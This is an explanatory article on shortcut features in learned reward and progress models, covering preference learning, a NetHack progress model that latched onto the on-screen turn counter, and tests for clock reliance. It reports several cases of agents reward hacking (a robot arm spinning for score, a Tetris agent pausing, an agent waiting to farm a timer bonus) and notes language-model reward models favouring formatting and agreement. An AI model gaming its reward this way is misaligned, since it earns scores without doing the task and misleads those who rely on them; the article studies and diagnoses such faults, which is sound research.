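# Removing shortcut features from the observations of learned reward and progress models

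## What learned reward models and shortcut features are

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that scores behaviour. Engineers use its scores to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots, to choose the best of several attempts at a task, or to monitor a task while it runs. A progress model is a reward model that estimates how far a task has advanced. A reward model can do very well in training without learning anything about the task if it relies on a trivial signal in the input that happens to correlate with the right answer, such as a clock in the corner of the screen. Researchers call such a signal a shortcut feature. Removing a shortcut feature from the input is fairly easy if someone can identify it, but much harder otherwise.

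The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a game screen or a camera frame, and responds with an action, such as a key press or a motor command. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Each step also produces a reward, a number rating what happened, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The reward is the agent's only information about what the task is, so if the reward is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task and may become very good at it.

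### Where the rewards come from

Some tasks, such as games that keep score, come with a reward, but most don't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write it. People can recognise a clean table, but it would be impractical for them to score everything the robot does, because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues collected a modest number of human judgments, trained a reward model to predict them, and used the model's predictions as the reward from then on. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgments, which took under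 an hour to give.

Each of those judgments was a comparison. A person watched two clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, because people turned out to compare clips more consistently than they could grade them. Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $A$. The model puts the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

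$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible (formally, it minimises the cross-entropy between predicted and actual choices). The same formula works for chatbots, with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips. Learning from comparisons has since become a standard stage of chatbot training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys it from a statistical perspective.

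The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a hundred points to every clip's score changes nothing. Liu and colleagues also describe the simplest version of the model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the preferred item and the rejected one. The model can therefore learn shortcuts, because any feature that differs in a consistent direction between preferred and rejected items can get weight, whether or not the people judging cared about it. For example, if the answers they liked tended to be longer, length can get weight.

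The other common source of labels is the timing of observations within a recording, which needs no judges and so scales easily. This approach assumes that when a person or robot completes a task, later moments are closer to completion. A frame 40% of the way through a successful recording gets the label 0.4. Alternatively, the model sees two observations from one recording and predicts their temporal distance, the number of steps between them. In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) trained a progress model to predict temporal distance in recorded games of NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and had to blank out the on-screen timer to make the model useful. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe temporal structure as the most common source of fully automatic labels in robotics.

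Time labels assume that progress keeps pace with time. Zhang and colleagues point out that it often doesn't. Reaching a subgoal may advance a task all at once, searching or careful alignment may produce a long plateau, and a robot can also undo what it has done. Time labels also create a shortcut problem, because elapsed time is the label itself, up to a change of scale, whereas a feature like length only correlates with human preference labels. A model can therefore predict the label almost perfectly from any clock in the input, such as a displayed timer, the position of a frame in the video or a count that grows steadily, and no knowledge of the task would improve on that prediction.

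### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) helped establish the general term by applying it to a range of failures that different fields had described under different names. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures of the same kind but drops to guessing when the positions are switched, because it learned position and ignored shape. A more realistic example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when a cow is on a beach, because it learned to rely mostly on the grass.

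Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its test results: it holds up on data drawn from the same source as the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. For a reward model the definition needs one change, because the different data come from the agent. A feature is then a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

1. It predicts the training label.
2. The network learns it more easily than it learns the task.
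3. It parts from the task once an agent optimises the score.

Because of the first condition, the usual check doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers normally test a model on data held back from training, but that data contains the same coincidence. In the star-and-moon pictures, a model can get the right answer from shape, position or even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and nothing in the data marks shape as the intended feature.

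The second condition determines which of the available solutions a network learns. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as easily learnable features that let the network stop learning once it has found them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual training objective for classifiers, which gives little incentive to learn other features once a simple predictor works, and partly to the usual optimisation method, which leans towards simple functions. Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, would not have relied on the position of the stars. More data helps less than one might hope, because a larger dataset gathered in the same way tends to contain the same coincidences.

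An early case shows how obscure a shortcut can be. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) tried to teach a network about objects without human labels. They cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. Recognising a cat's ear and a cat's eye makes this possible, so the task should teach the network about cats. Doersch and colleagues expected shortcuts, so they left a gap of about half a patch to keep lines and textures from running straight across the border, and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels.

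The network found another shortcut in the colour fringes left by camera lenses. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre relative to the rest. The result is faint green and magenta fringes that vary with distance and direction from the centre. A network that detects these fringes can infer where each patch was relative to the lens, and therefore where the patches were relative to each other, without knowing anything about cats. Doersch and colleagues discovered this when they checked which patches the network treated as similar and found that some matches came from the same place in their photographs, regardless of what they showed.

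To check, they trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green-magenta component from every pixel, an almost invisible change, and the error rose to 0.321, a bit more than half of the way back to guessing. The results don't show whether the remaining advantage over guessing came from fringe information that survived the treatment or from ordinary content, since skies tend to be at the top of photographs.

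Such remainders matter because a network that loses one source of an easy signal may use another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help because the tool could infer gender from other entries, such as the name of a women's college.

### What the score should follow

Calling a feature a "shortcut" implies that the network should have learned something else. Bruce and colleagues wanted "semantically meaningful" representations of progress. Here, the task state means the set of the task's conditions that hold at a given moment, regardless of how much time has passed. A score is semantically meaningful if it changes when the task state changes and stays constant otherwise.

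Suppose a robot has to move four cups from a table to a shelf. A meaningful score rises as each cup reaches the shelf, stays level while the robot fumbles for its grip, and falls if a cup ends up back on the table. A score that tracks elapsed time rises steadily throughout. The two scores look much alike on recordings of fast, successful attempts, which are what these models usually train on.

Minderer and colleagues point out that it is hard to call any feature worthless when a network will later serve many unknown purposes, because someone could always think of a purpose that needs it. A watermark, for example, is useless for recognising dogs but necessary for detecting watermarks. This is less of a problem for reward models, because their task is fixed in advance and one can ask whether each feature belongs to the task state.

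However, Zhang and colleagues note that a single observation may not reveal the task state. For example, picking up the first cup can look just like picking up the second. The model then needs some memory of what came before, which also lets it estimate elapsed time fairly well. The information the task requires can therefore mix elapsed time with progress.

### Why optimisation makes it worse

A classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes on unusual inputs, such as cows on a beach. These mistakes can be serious, but they don't make such inputs more common. With a reward model, the inputs that cause mistakes can become more common, because training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest.

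Liu and colleagues put this in statistical terms. Let $u$ be the true value of a behaviour and $\hat r$ the score that the reward model gives it, and write the error as $e = \hat r - u$. A model can have a small average error on its training data. But an optimiser selects behaviours with a high $\hat r$, which can come from a high $u$ or a high $e$, so it tends to favour behaviours that the model overrates. Those behaviours may have been rare or absent in the training data, where nobody has measured the model's error on them. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. Getting a high score without the value it was supposed to measure is commonly called reward hacking.

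Suppose a reward model is trained on recordings in which the share of the task completed, $s$, always equals the share of the time elapsed, $c$. A model that scores $\alpha s + \beta c$ fits these recordings perfectly whenever $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the recordings don't determine how much weight each feature gets. If the shortcut, elapsed time, is easier to learn, $\beta$ ends up near 1, and an agent that does nothing until time runs out gets a final score near 1.

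With $\beta$ at one half, the idle agent would receive half the full reward and a working agent would receive all of it, so there would still be a reason to work. A clock that runs at the same speed whatever the agent does adds the same amount to the reward for every behaviour, so it weakens the incentive without reversing it. Features the agent can control are a worse problem. For example, if an agent can easily add words to an answer without limit, even a small weight on length can eventually outweigh everything else.

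Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in Pong, the video-game version of table tennis. When they trained the reward model only on human judgments gathered at the start, it captured just part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. No single shortcut feature explains this, but it shows that an agent trained on an incomplete reward can learn behavior nobody wanted. To correct the problem, they kept collecting judgments while the agent trained, so that people could give low ratings to new odd behavior as it appeared. A progress model that is trained once on old recordings and then frozen, like the one Bruce and colleagues used, isn't corrected in this way.

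Hand-written rewards have this problem too. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. People can at least read a hand-written rule to find the flaw, whereas a learned reward model's rule is stored in millions of weights and can't be read that way.

The pattern persists in recent language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists formatting and agreement with the user among the attributes that reward models wrongly tie to high scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls amplifying such surface traits the most common form of reward hacking.

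General safeguards help only partly. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point limits how far it can exploit the reward model, but doesn't change the reward model itself. Averaging several reward models reduces the effect of any single model's quirks, but it works poorly against shortcuts because models trained on the same data are likely to learn the same easy feature. More targeted methods exist, but *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in reward models, observes that many of them rely on fixed rules of thumb or a predefined list of shortcut features.

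## How a visible clock took over a progress model in NetHack

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player guides a hero down through more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels to fetch an amulet and bring it back out. The game is displayed as a grid of text characters, with the hero as an @ sign. A full game can take an experienced player more than 24 hours and 30,000 actions. An agent chooses from 121 actions at every step, so one that starts by acting at random will almost never reach a distant goal. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) turned the game into a research benchmark. Its agents found the Oracle, a character several levels down, in only one episode, by luck.

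Bruce and colleagues designed Explore Like Experts to give the agent a second reward, on top of the task's own, that would guide it roughly where good players go. The method first trains a progress model on recordings of human play, then freezes the model and adds its output to the reward while the agent learns.

### The recordings

The public server nethack.alt.org had about 7 million recorded sessions when Bruce and colleagues wrote their paper. The recordings show the screen but not the keys players pressed, so an agent can't simply copy their actions. The players range from beginners and scripted bots to some of the best in the world.

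To get good play, Bruce and colleagues kept only sessions from the ten players with the highest Z-score, a community ranking. A player's first win with a character role earns one point, the second win with that role earns half a point, the third earns a third, and so on. They also dropped sessions with non-standard screen layouts or fewer than 100 steps, which left 16,478 sessions with about 184 million transitions. The public release, Google DeepMind's *NAO Top 10 Dataset*, stores each screen as 24 rows of 80 coloured characters. A session runs from login to logout, so one game can span several sessions.

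Bruce and colleagues tried datasets ranging from the single best player's games to those of the top hundred players. The top ten players' games gave the best results on the hardest task, finding the Oracle. They attribute this to that dataset having the largest share of early-game play, which is where all their tasks take place.

### From two screens to a reward

For two screens at positions $i$ and $j$ in the same recording, the label for their temporal distance is

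$$y_{ij} = \operatorname{sgn}(j-i)\,\log(1+|j-i|)$$

The sign is positive if the second screen came later and negative if it came earlier. The logarithm keeps long gaps from dominating. A gap of 8 steps becomes 2.197, one of 1,000 becomes 6.909, and one of 10,000, the longest used in training, becomes 9.210. *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training* (Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, adds that the gaps are drawn from a log-uniform distribution, so a gap between 1 and 10 steps is about as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. Training minimises the mean squared error, the average of $(y_{ij} - f(s_i, s_j))^2$, where $f$ is the model's prediction for screens $s_i$ and $s_j$.

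While the agent plays, the model compares the current screen with the one from $k = 8$ steps earlier. The agent's total reward is

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r_t + 0.01\, f'(s_{t-8}, s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the task's own reward and $f'$ is the prediction converted from the logarithmic scale back into steps. The function that undoes the label's logarithm is

$$f' = \operatorname{sgn}(f)\,(e^{|f|} - 1)$$

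The paper gives $\operatorname{sgn}(f)(e^{f}+1)$ here, which appears to be a misprint. It can't be the inverse, because it would turn a prediction of 2.197 into 10 steps instead of 8, and a prediction of −2.197 into about −1.1 instead of −8. Bruce and colleagues describe the step as a return to linear space, so they presumably meant the version with the minus sign.

Predicting time can produce a useful reward even though the two screens are always 8 steps apart when the agent plays, because the model isn't told that the gap is fixed. It was trained on gaps of all sizes in both directions, and a model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average label of all the pairs that look alike to it.

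The bonus is large when the agent quickly does something that separates early expert screens from late ones. If two screens differ only in that the hero has moved a few squares along a corridor, the prediction is near zero, because experts walk corridors both ways and the positive and negative labels roughly cancel. If the second screen instead shows the hero one dungeon level deeper, the prediction is positive, because the deeper screen usually comes later in expert play. If pairs of expert screens that differ this way are typically 300 steps apart, the prediction is about $\log 301$, and an agent that descends a level within 8 steps gets a bonus of about $0.01 \times 300 = 3$.

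Bruce and colleagues show the same effect in a toy world, a grid of 200 by 200 squares with the goal at the far right. The demonstrator moved at random 97.5% of the time and headed for the goal the rest of the time. The progress model still learned that squares to the right tend to come later, because the random moves cancel out over many recordings and leave a slight drift toward the goal. An agent using the model's output soon took nearly direct paths, while the same agent without it was still far from the shortest path after 20,000 episodes.

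All of this relies on the observations not revealing exactly how much time has passed. If the grid world had a step counter in the corner, the model could predict every label correctly without using the hero's position.

### What the turn counter measures

NetHack has such a counter. According to NetHackWiki, it appears in the bottom right corner of the screen if the player turns on the option. Bruce and colleagues used a version of the learning environment that showed it to the agent.

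The counter measures game turns, which aren't quite the same as the recording steps that the label measures. For example, NetHackWiki's *Speed* explains that a "fast" hero gets four moves every three turns on average. But the logarithm makes this mismatch almost harmless. A constant ratio of 4 to 3 shifts the logarithm of a long gap by about 0.29, whether the gap is 300 steps or 3,000, on a scale that goes up to 9.2. So the counter still predicts the label very well even when turns and steps differ somewhat.

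The turn count is a poor predictor of how far the player has got. NetHackWiki says one player may win comfortably in 40,000 turns while another needs 80,000 just to gather the right equipment. The fastest win on record took 2,135 turns, and the longest game on nethack.alt.org, as of June 2024, lasted 49 million.

### What a timer-reading model rewards

Suppose the counter goes up by one at every step and the model reads nothing else. The two screens it compares are always 8 steps apart, so the counter differs by 8 and the prediction is $\log 9 \approx 2.197$. This converts back to 8 steps, and multiplying by the weight of 0.01 gives a bonus of 0.08. The agent gets this bonus whether it finds a staircase or walks in circles.

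A constant bonus like this can't guide exploration, because it favours no action over any other. In the sparse-reward tasks, the agent gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, so it has almost nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal.

I say almost because the bonus continues only while the hero is alive.

 Rewards count for less the later they come (by 0.3% per step in these experiments), so surviving another $T$ steps brings a bonus worth

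$$B(T) = 0.08 \times \frac{1 - 0.997^{T}}{1 - 0.997}$$

This is about 6.9 for 100 steps and 25.3 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 26.7. Deeper levels are more dangerous, so the bonus gives the agent a mild reason to stay where it is rather than explore. The bonus is too small to make the agent avoid a goal it knows about, since reaching the goal brings 1,000 and forfeits at most 26.7 by ending the episode. It does harm earlier, while the agent is still looking for a goal it is unlikely to find.

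The real counter doesn't go up by exactly one per step, and the agent has some control over it. Checking the inventory or changing the options takes no turns, while putting a number before a command repeats it for several turns. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), an agent with the full set of NetHack actions learned a three-keypress sequence that makes the hero wait for 99 turns and heal.

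If the model treats each turn as one step, the bonus depends on the agent's behaviour like this:

| What the agent does | Turns per 8 steps, on average | Bonus per step, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary actions at normal speed | 8 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary actions with a "fast" hero | 6 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary actions with a hero slowed to half speed by a heavy load | 16 | 0.16 |
| Navigating menus | 0 | 0 |
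| Repeating the three-key wait | 264 | 2.64 |

Some of these incentives are perverse. The bonus falls when the character gains extra speed, which NetHackWiki describes as almost mandatory for winning, and rises when the character carries too much. Waiting earns 33 times as much bonus per step as ordinary play.

Over a whole game, the bonus adds up to about 0.08 per turn however the agent spends its turns, since each turn falls within eight overlapping comparisons and adds 0.01 to each. Waiting therefore doesn't increase the bonus per turn, but the agent gets the bonus sooner and values early rewards more. Hunger limits how long the agent can wait, because it grows every turn and the hero eventually starves.

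The zero for menus isn't entirely bad. Küttler and colleagues deliberately subtract 0.001 from the reward whenever an action fails to advance the counter, such as walking into a wall. Losing a bonus of 0.08 deters agents much more, though, and they need menus to cast spells, take things out of containers and pick items from a pile. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that many agents already struggle with menus because they can't see them properly.

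The table follows from the formula and a simplifying assumption. A real network would learn the average relation between turns and steps in the recordings, where players also use repeat commands, so it would probably score long waits lower than the table shows. Bruce and colleagues report the simpler problem that even meaningless random behaviour usually advances the game's clock. They don't describe agents that overload themselves or wait on purpose.

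### Training with and without the timer

To measure the effect, Bruce and colleagues trained the progress model with the counter visible and again with zeros in its place. The median training loss over three runs fell much lower with the counter, so anyone choosing between the two models by prediction error would have picked that one.

They then checked which parts of the screen each model relied on, using saliency maps. A saliency map shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. It does this by taking the gradient of the absolute prediction with respect to the current screen:

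$$\left|\nabla_{s_t}\, |f(s_{t-k}, s_t)|\right|$$

Large gradient values appear as bright cells. When the counter was visible, almost all the bright cells were on it, and it accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gradient. Masking the counter shifted the bright cells to the dungeon map and the hero's statistics.

Finally, they trained agents with each model on two of the sparse tasks. In Depth 4, the agent must reach the fourth dungeon level, and in Oracle, it must find the Oracle, who is between four and eight levels below the start. On both tasks, the agents explored poorly when the progress model's input included the counter, and did much better when it didn't.

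This last comparison is the most convincing of the three because the two sets of agents differed only in whether their progress model had access to the counter. A gradient only measures how the model responds to small changes, and a low training loss could come from a better understanding of the game. The agent comparison covers only two tasks in one game, so it doesn't show how much damage a clock does elsewhere.

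Only about 55% of the masked model's predictions were within 50% of the true value, which Bruce and colleagues attributed to the many different routes a game can take between two distant screens. A model that only read the turn counter could do better on this measure, since treating turns as steps gives an answer only about 25% too low even for a "fast" hero. The masked model gave a more useful reward despite being less accurate, because its errors came from having no access to the time.

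### What the masked model learned

Without the counter, the model was sensitive to dungeon level, experience level, ability scores, gold, magic power, armour class and the game's score. In a typical episode, its estimates peaked when the hero explored new parts of the dungeon, gained an experience level or took the stairs down. Any reasonable description of progress in NetHack would include most of these.

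The score is more doubtful. Bruce and colleagues say it isn't a meaningful measure of progress and that maximising it doesn't lead agents towards finishing the game. Küttler and colleagues call it a sensible proxy for incremental progress, since it depends partly on how deep the hero has gone. But Matthews and colleagues note that an agent can raise it indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. The score also tends to grow as a game goes on, so it can act as a leftover proxy, a feature that still carries some of the clock's information after the clock is removed.

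Bruce and colleagues masked the timer but left the score visible, so their results don't show how much the model relied on the score as a substitute clock. Their agents at least didn't stay on the first level. They descended quickly and were more reckless than human players. Over the first 500 steps, they accumulated more estimated progress than the experts whose games had been used to train the model. That doesn't mean they played better, because only the agents were optimising the estimate, and careful play that keeps a hero alive for 30,000 actions may look slow over the first 500.

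For the main experiments, Bruce and colleagues compared their method with four others and with the same underlying agent, Muesli, on its own. Every method had the timer masked, and every agent trained for a billion steps with five random seeds. Three of the rival methods also learned from the expert recordings:

- FORM learns which screen tends to follow which in expert play and rewards the agent for similar transitions.
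- BCO guesses the missing actions and trains the agent to imitate them.
- GAIfO trains a second network to tell the agent's transitions from the experts', and rewards the agent for passing as an expert.

The fourth, RND, uses no recordings and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar observations.

Bruce and colleagues report that their method succeeded on four of the seven tasks where the competing methods got no reward. In a statistical test that compared randomly drawn runs across all tasks, their method beat BCO, GAIfO, RND and plain Muesli with at least 85% confidence, but the figure was only about 70% against FORM, which did well on the easier tasks. With only five seeds, the lead over FORM is far from certain, though FORM struggled on the hardest tasks.

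An intermediate human player found the Oracle in 48.2% of 170 games and needed about 899 steps when successful. The agents' episodes on the Oracle task averaged 547 steps.

The results were weaker on tasks that already give frequent rewards for raising the score or uncovering the map. Bruce and colleagues say their method roughly matched the others on these tasks, but Mazoure and colleagues later wrote that it does worse than the baseline there. They suspect that reducing the recordings to a single number loses useful information, so they also used the recordings to pre-train the part of the network that interprets the screen. This pre-training helped the agent learn faster on tasks with frequent rewards but failed by itself on tasks with sparse rewards, so they kept the progress reward for those.

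NetHack remains unsolved in 2026, according to Matthews and colleagues. Their agents trained for 40 billion steps, 40 times as many as those of Bruce and colleagues, and reached the Oracle and the entrance to a side branch called Sokoban more consistently than agents in earlier work. Matthews and colleagues chose the rewards by hand. The main one counts newly revealed map squares, and others reward better armour and more experience, both of which the masked progress model had also learned from recordings. They prefer map squares to score because the dungeon has a finite number of them. An agent therefore can't collect the reward forever in one place, the way it could with a bonus for passing turns.

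### What Bruce and colleagues left open

Masking worked in NetHack because someone knew where the counter was and that it didn't matter to the task. Bruce and colleagues note that in other environments the timing information may be subtler and harder to remove. They suggest unsupervised methods for later work, which would separate out such features without labels, but they didn't try one.

They also point out that removing the clock isn't always right. In a task such as balancing a pole, success means that nothing changes. Two screens from a good attempt look the same whichever came first, so a progress model without a clock would predict zero, and the agent would get no bonus. With a visible timer, the model would give a steady bonus for as long as the pole stays up. That is close to the right reward for this task, although a constant bonus was useless for finding the Oracle. Tasks that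 repeat a cycle have a similar problem, because the end of one round looks like the start of the next.

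## How to tell whether a model follows the task or the clock

Bruce and colleagues already suspected that the turn counter was a shortcut for their progress model, and they could train agents in the game to see which version of the model helped. Someone building a reward model for a robot often doesn't know which feature to suspect and has no easy way to try the model out. Test accuracy, which people usually check first, is very little help, but there are several other ways to tell whether the model is following the clock. The simplest needs only the trained model, while the most convincing need recordings in which time passes but progress on the task stops or reverses.

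### Why high test accuracy isn't enough

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the test accuracy of learned rewards with their actual usefulness on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which supplied the training labels and allowed a final check of the results.

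Adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy produced good and bad recordings. A reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons between such recordings and tested on 1,770 comparisons among 60 recordings it hadn't seen. One policy was then trained on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
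|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not from poor reinforcement learning. On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than it gave the policy that could do the task (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher).

The test set came from the same noisy experts as the training set, so it couldn't reveal the fault. In Reacher, the reward model correctly rated a folded arm below an arm that reached the target. The policy then learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds not found in the training recordings, and the model rated that above reaching the target.

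Test accuracy isn't even reliable for choosing between models. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preference labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached only 98.5%. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the underlying problem reward confusion. Much larger reward models from 2026 still have it, as the drawer experiments below show.

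Reliance on a clock is even harder to detect this way, because a model that uses the clock will predict time labels better than one that has learned the task.

### Input gradients

A gradient check, like the saliency maps that pointed to the timer in NetHack, needs only the trained model and some inputs.

In Reacher, Tien and colleagues found two faults this way. The model's score rose when the arm's tip moved away from the target along one axis, and it also rose slightly with the speed of the joints. The second gradient was small, because fast movement and high reward were only weakly related in the training recordings. But to a first approximation, what a feature adds to the score is its gradient times how far it moves:

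$$\Delta \hat r \approx \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i$$

A spinning arm can make $\Delta x_i$ very large, so even a faint gradient was enough to make spinning rewarding. Anyone who checks only the brightest spots on a gradient map could miss such a feature. How far a feature can move depends on what an optimising agent can do with it, which may not be clear until someone trains one.

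A gradient can show that a model responds to a feature, but not whether the feature is a legitimate signal. The masked NetHack model responded to both dungeon level and the game's score, and only someone who knows the game can tell that the score is the more doubtful signal.

The Feeding task is harder still because the suspicious feature was legitimate. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, $|d|$. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the model learned the signed difference $d$ instead, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In front of the mouth, $d$ and $|d|$ have the same slope, so a gradient map made from ordinary recordings would look fine.

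A map without a bright patch doesn't rule out a clock, because the timing information may not be in the picture. An on-screen timer shows up as a bright patch, but a model that receives a series of frames might infer the time from a frame's position in the series or from the number of frames so far.

### Retraining without the suspected feature

If a feature seems to be a shortcut, the next step is to remove it, retrain the model and check whether agents do better. This requires an independent measure of success, but people usually train reward models because they lack one.

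The test worked well in Reacher. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and on how hard the motors work, so joint angles and speeds are irrelevant to it. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and the more of them Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the policy did.

In Feeding, the same treatment didn't help, because the model's main error involved the spoon's position, which the task requires. In Itch Scratching, the robot still couldn't scratch after the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, gave the model everything the true reward used, added data, enlarged the network and used perfect labels. The robot improved sharply only when the model received a ready-made input indicating whether the robot had just performed a proper scratch. So a feature may be a shortcut even if removing it doesn't help, because the model may have another fault as well.

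Removing too much is also a risk. When the reward model's observations for Feeding left out the food, the policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations succeeded 99.0% of the time, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

### Predicting from elapsed time alone

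A time-only predictor guesses the label only from how long a recording has been running. It tests the data, so it doesn't need a model. If its guesses are good, a model could do well in training using elapsed time alone.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) applied this to robot policies with a memory. These policies choose a robot's actions and are not reward models, but both can learn to treat elapsed time as progress. In PickXtimes, a simulated robot has to pick up and place a cube one to five times and then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets a given number of times. The scene looks much the same before the second repetition as before the third, so the robot needs to remember how many it has done.

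For each moment in a demonstration, the predictor guessed the number of completed repetitions most common at that time in other demonstrations. Its accuracy was 89% on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes, about double the accuracy of always guessing the most common number overall. Demonstrations on real robots can also have a regular pace. On demonstrations with three repetitions from two datasets of human-operated real robots, the predictor was right more than 92% of the time, though it did worse on real data with a less regular pace.

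These figures show that a policy would benefit from using a clock, but they don't show whether any particular policy uses one. For a progress model trained on time labels, the test is trivial because time predicts those labels perfectly. The test is informative when the labels come from people who judged the state of the task.

The same baseline can also expose a weak metric. Researchers often evaluate progress models by value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames, averaged over successful recordings. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scored elapsed time as if it were a model's output, without using the video. Elapsed time got a VOC of 1.000, while the best real model tested reached 0.929. But elapsed time got a falling F1 of zero, because it never goes down and so can't reflect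 a setback.

A low VOC on successful recordings is still a warning sign, since a good model's scores should mostly rise there. But a high VOC doesn't show whether a model follows the task or the clock, or even that its scores are roughly right. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar rank correlation with time alongside the average error. In one test, a model called ProgressLM had a rank correlation of 0.99, but its estimates were off by an average of 16.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

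### Adding time in which nothing happens

Testing whether a model uses the clock requires separating elapsed time from progress on the task. The easiest way is to let time pass while nothing happens. A model that follows the task should then estimate the same progress as before.

Zhang and An tested a publicly released policy whose memory holds 32 time-stamped frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far. They made the robot stand still twice for five seconds. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on PickXtimes, and from 44 to 10 on SwingXtimes. In nearly all the failures, the robot stopped before it had done enough repetitions. The policy had overestimated its progress, as if the robot had been working while it stood still. All the remaining successes were in episodes that required only one repetition.

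Because the pause itself might have disturbed the robot, a second version of the experiment kept the same pause but left its frames out of the robot's memory. Success returned to within three episodes of normal, so the damage came from the frames recorded in memory.

Another test left the robot alone and changed only the time stamps. When the stamps ran at 1.5 times normal speed, successes on PickXtimes fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early stop. At half speed, the robot did extra repetitions. This is stronger evidence than the pauses alone, because an unfamiliar input could make a policy fail in many ways, but a policy that reads the clock should stop early when the stamps run fast and late when they run slow.

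A further test used two 15-second pauses. A policy that counted the pauses as a repetition, whatever their length, would stop one repetition short. A policy that responded to their full length should stop after at most one repetition, however many the task required. Of the 36 early stops, 34 came after at most one repetition, as did all 29 early stops when the test was repeated on fresh episodes.

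These experiments also show that retraining can give misleading results. Zhang and An trained a new policy without any time stamps. Changing the stamps did not affect it, so it would have passed a test of the stamps alone. But two five-second pauses still cut its successes to 21 and 14 out of 50. Frames from the pause took up places in the memory, which acted as a proxy for the missing stamps. It is unclear which property of those frames the policy relied on. Comparisons between separately trained policies are also noisy, since repeats of the same training run differed by up to 12 successes out of 50.

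A test that uses only pauses could miss some failures, because a robot can also move without making progress on the task. Another policy, whose memory kept the parts of the picture that changed, handled pauses better but did much worse when the robot rolled its wrist back and forth without moving anything. On PickXtimes, a third policy, SimpleMemVLA, lost three successes out of 50 to pauses and 12 to wrist movements.

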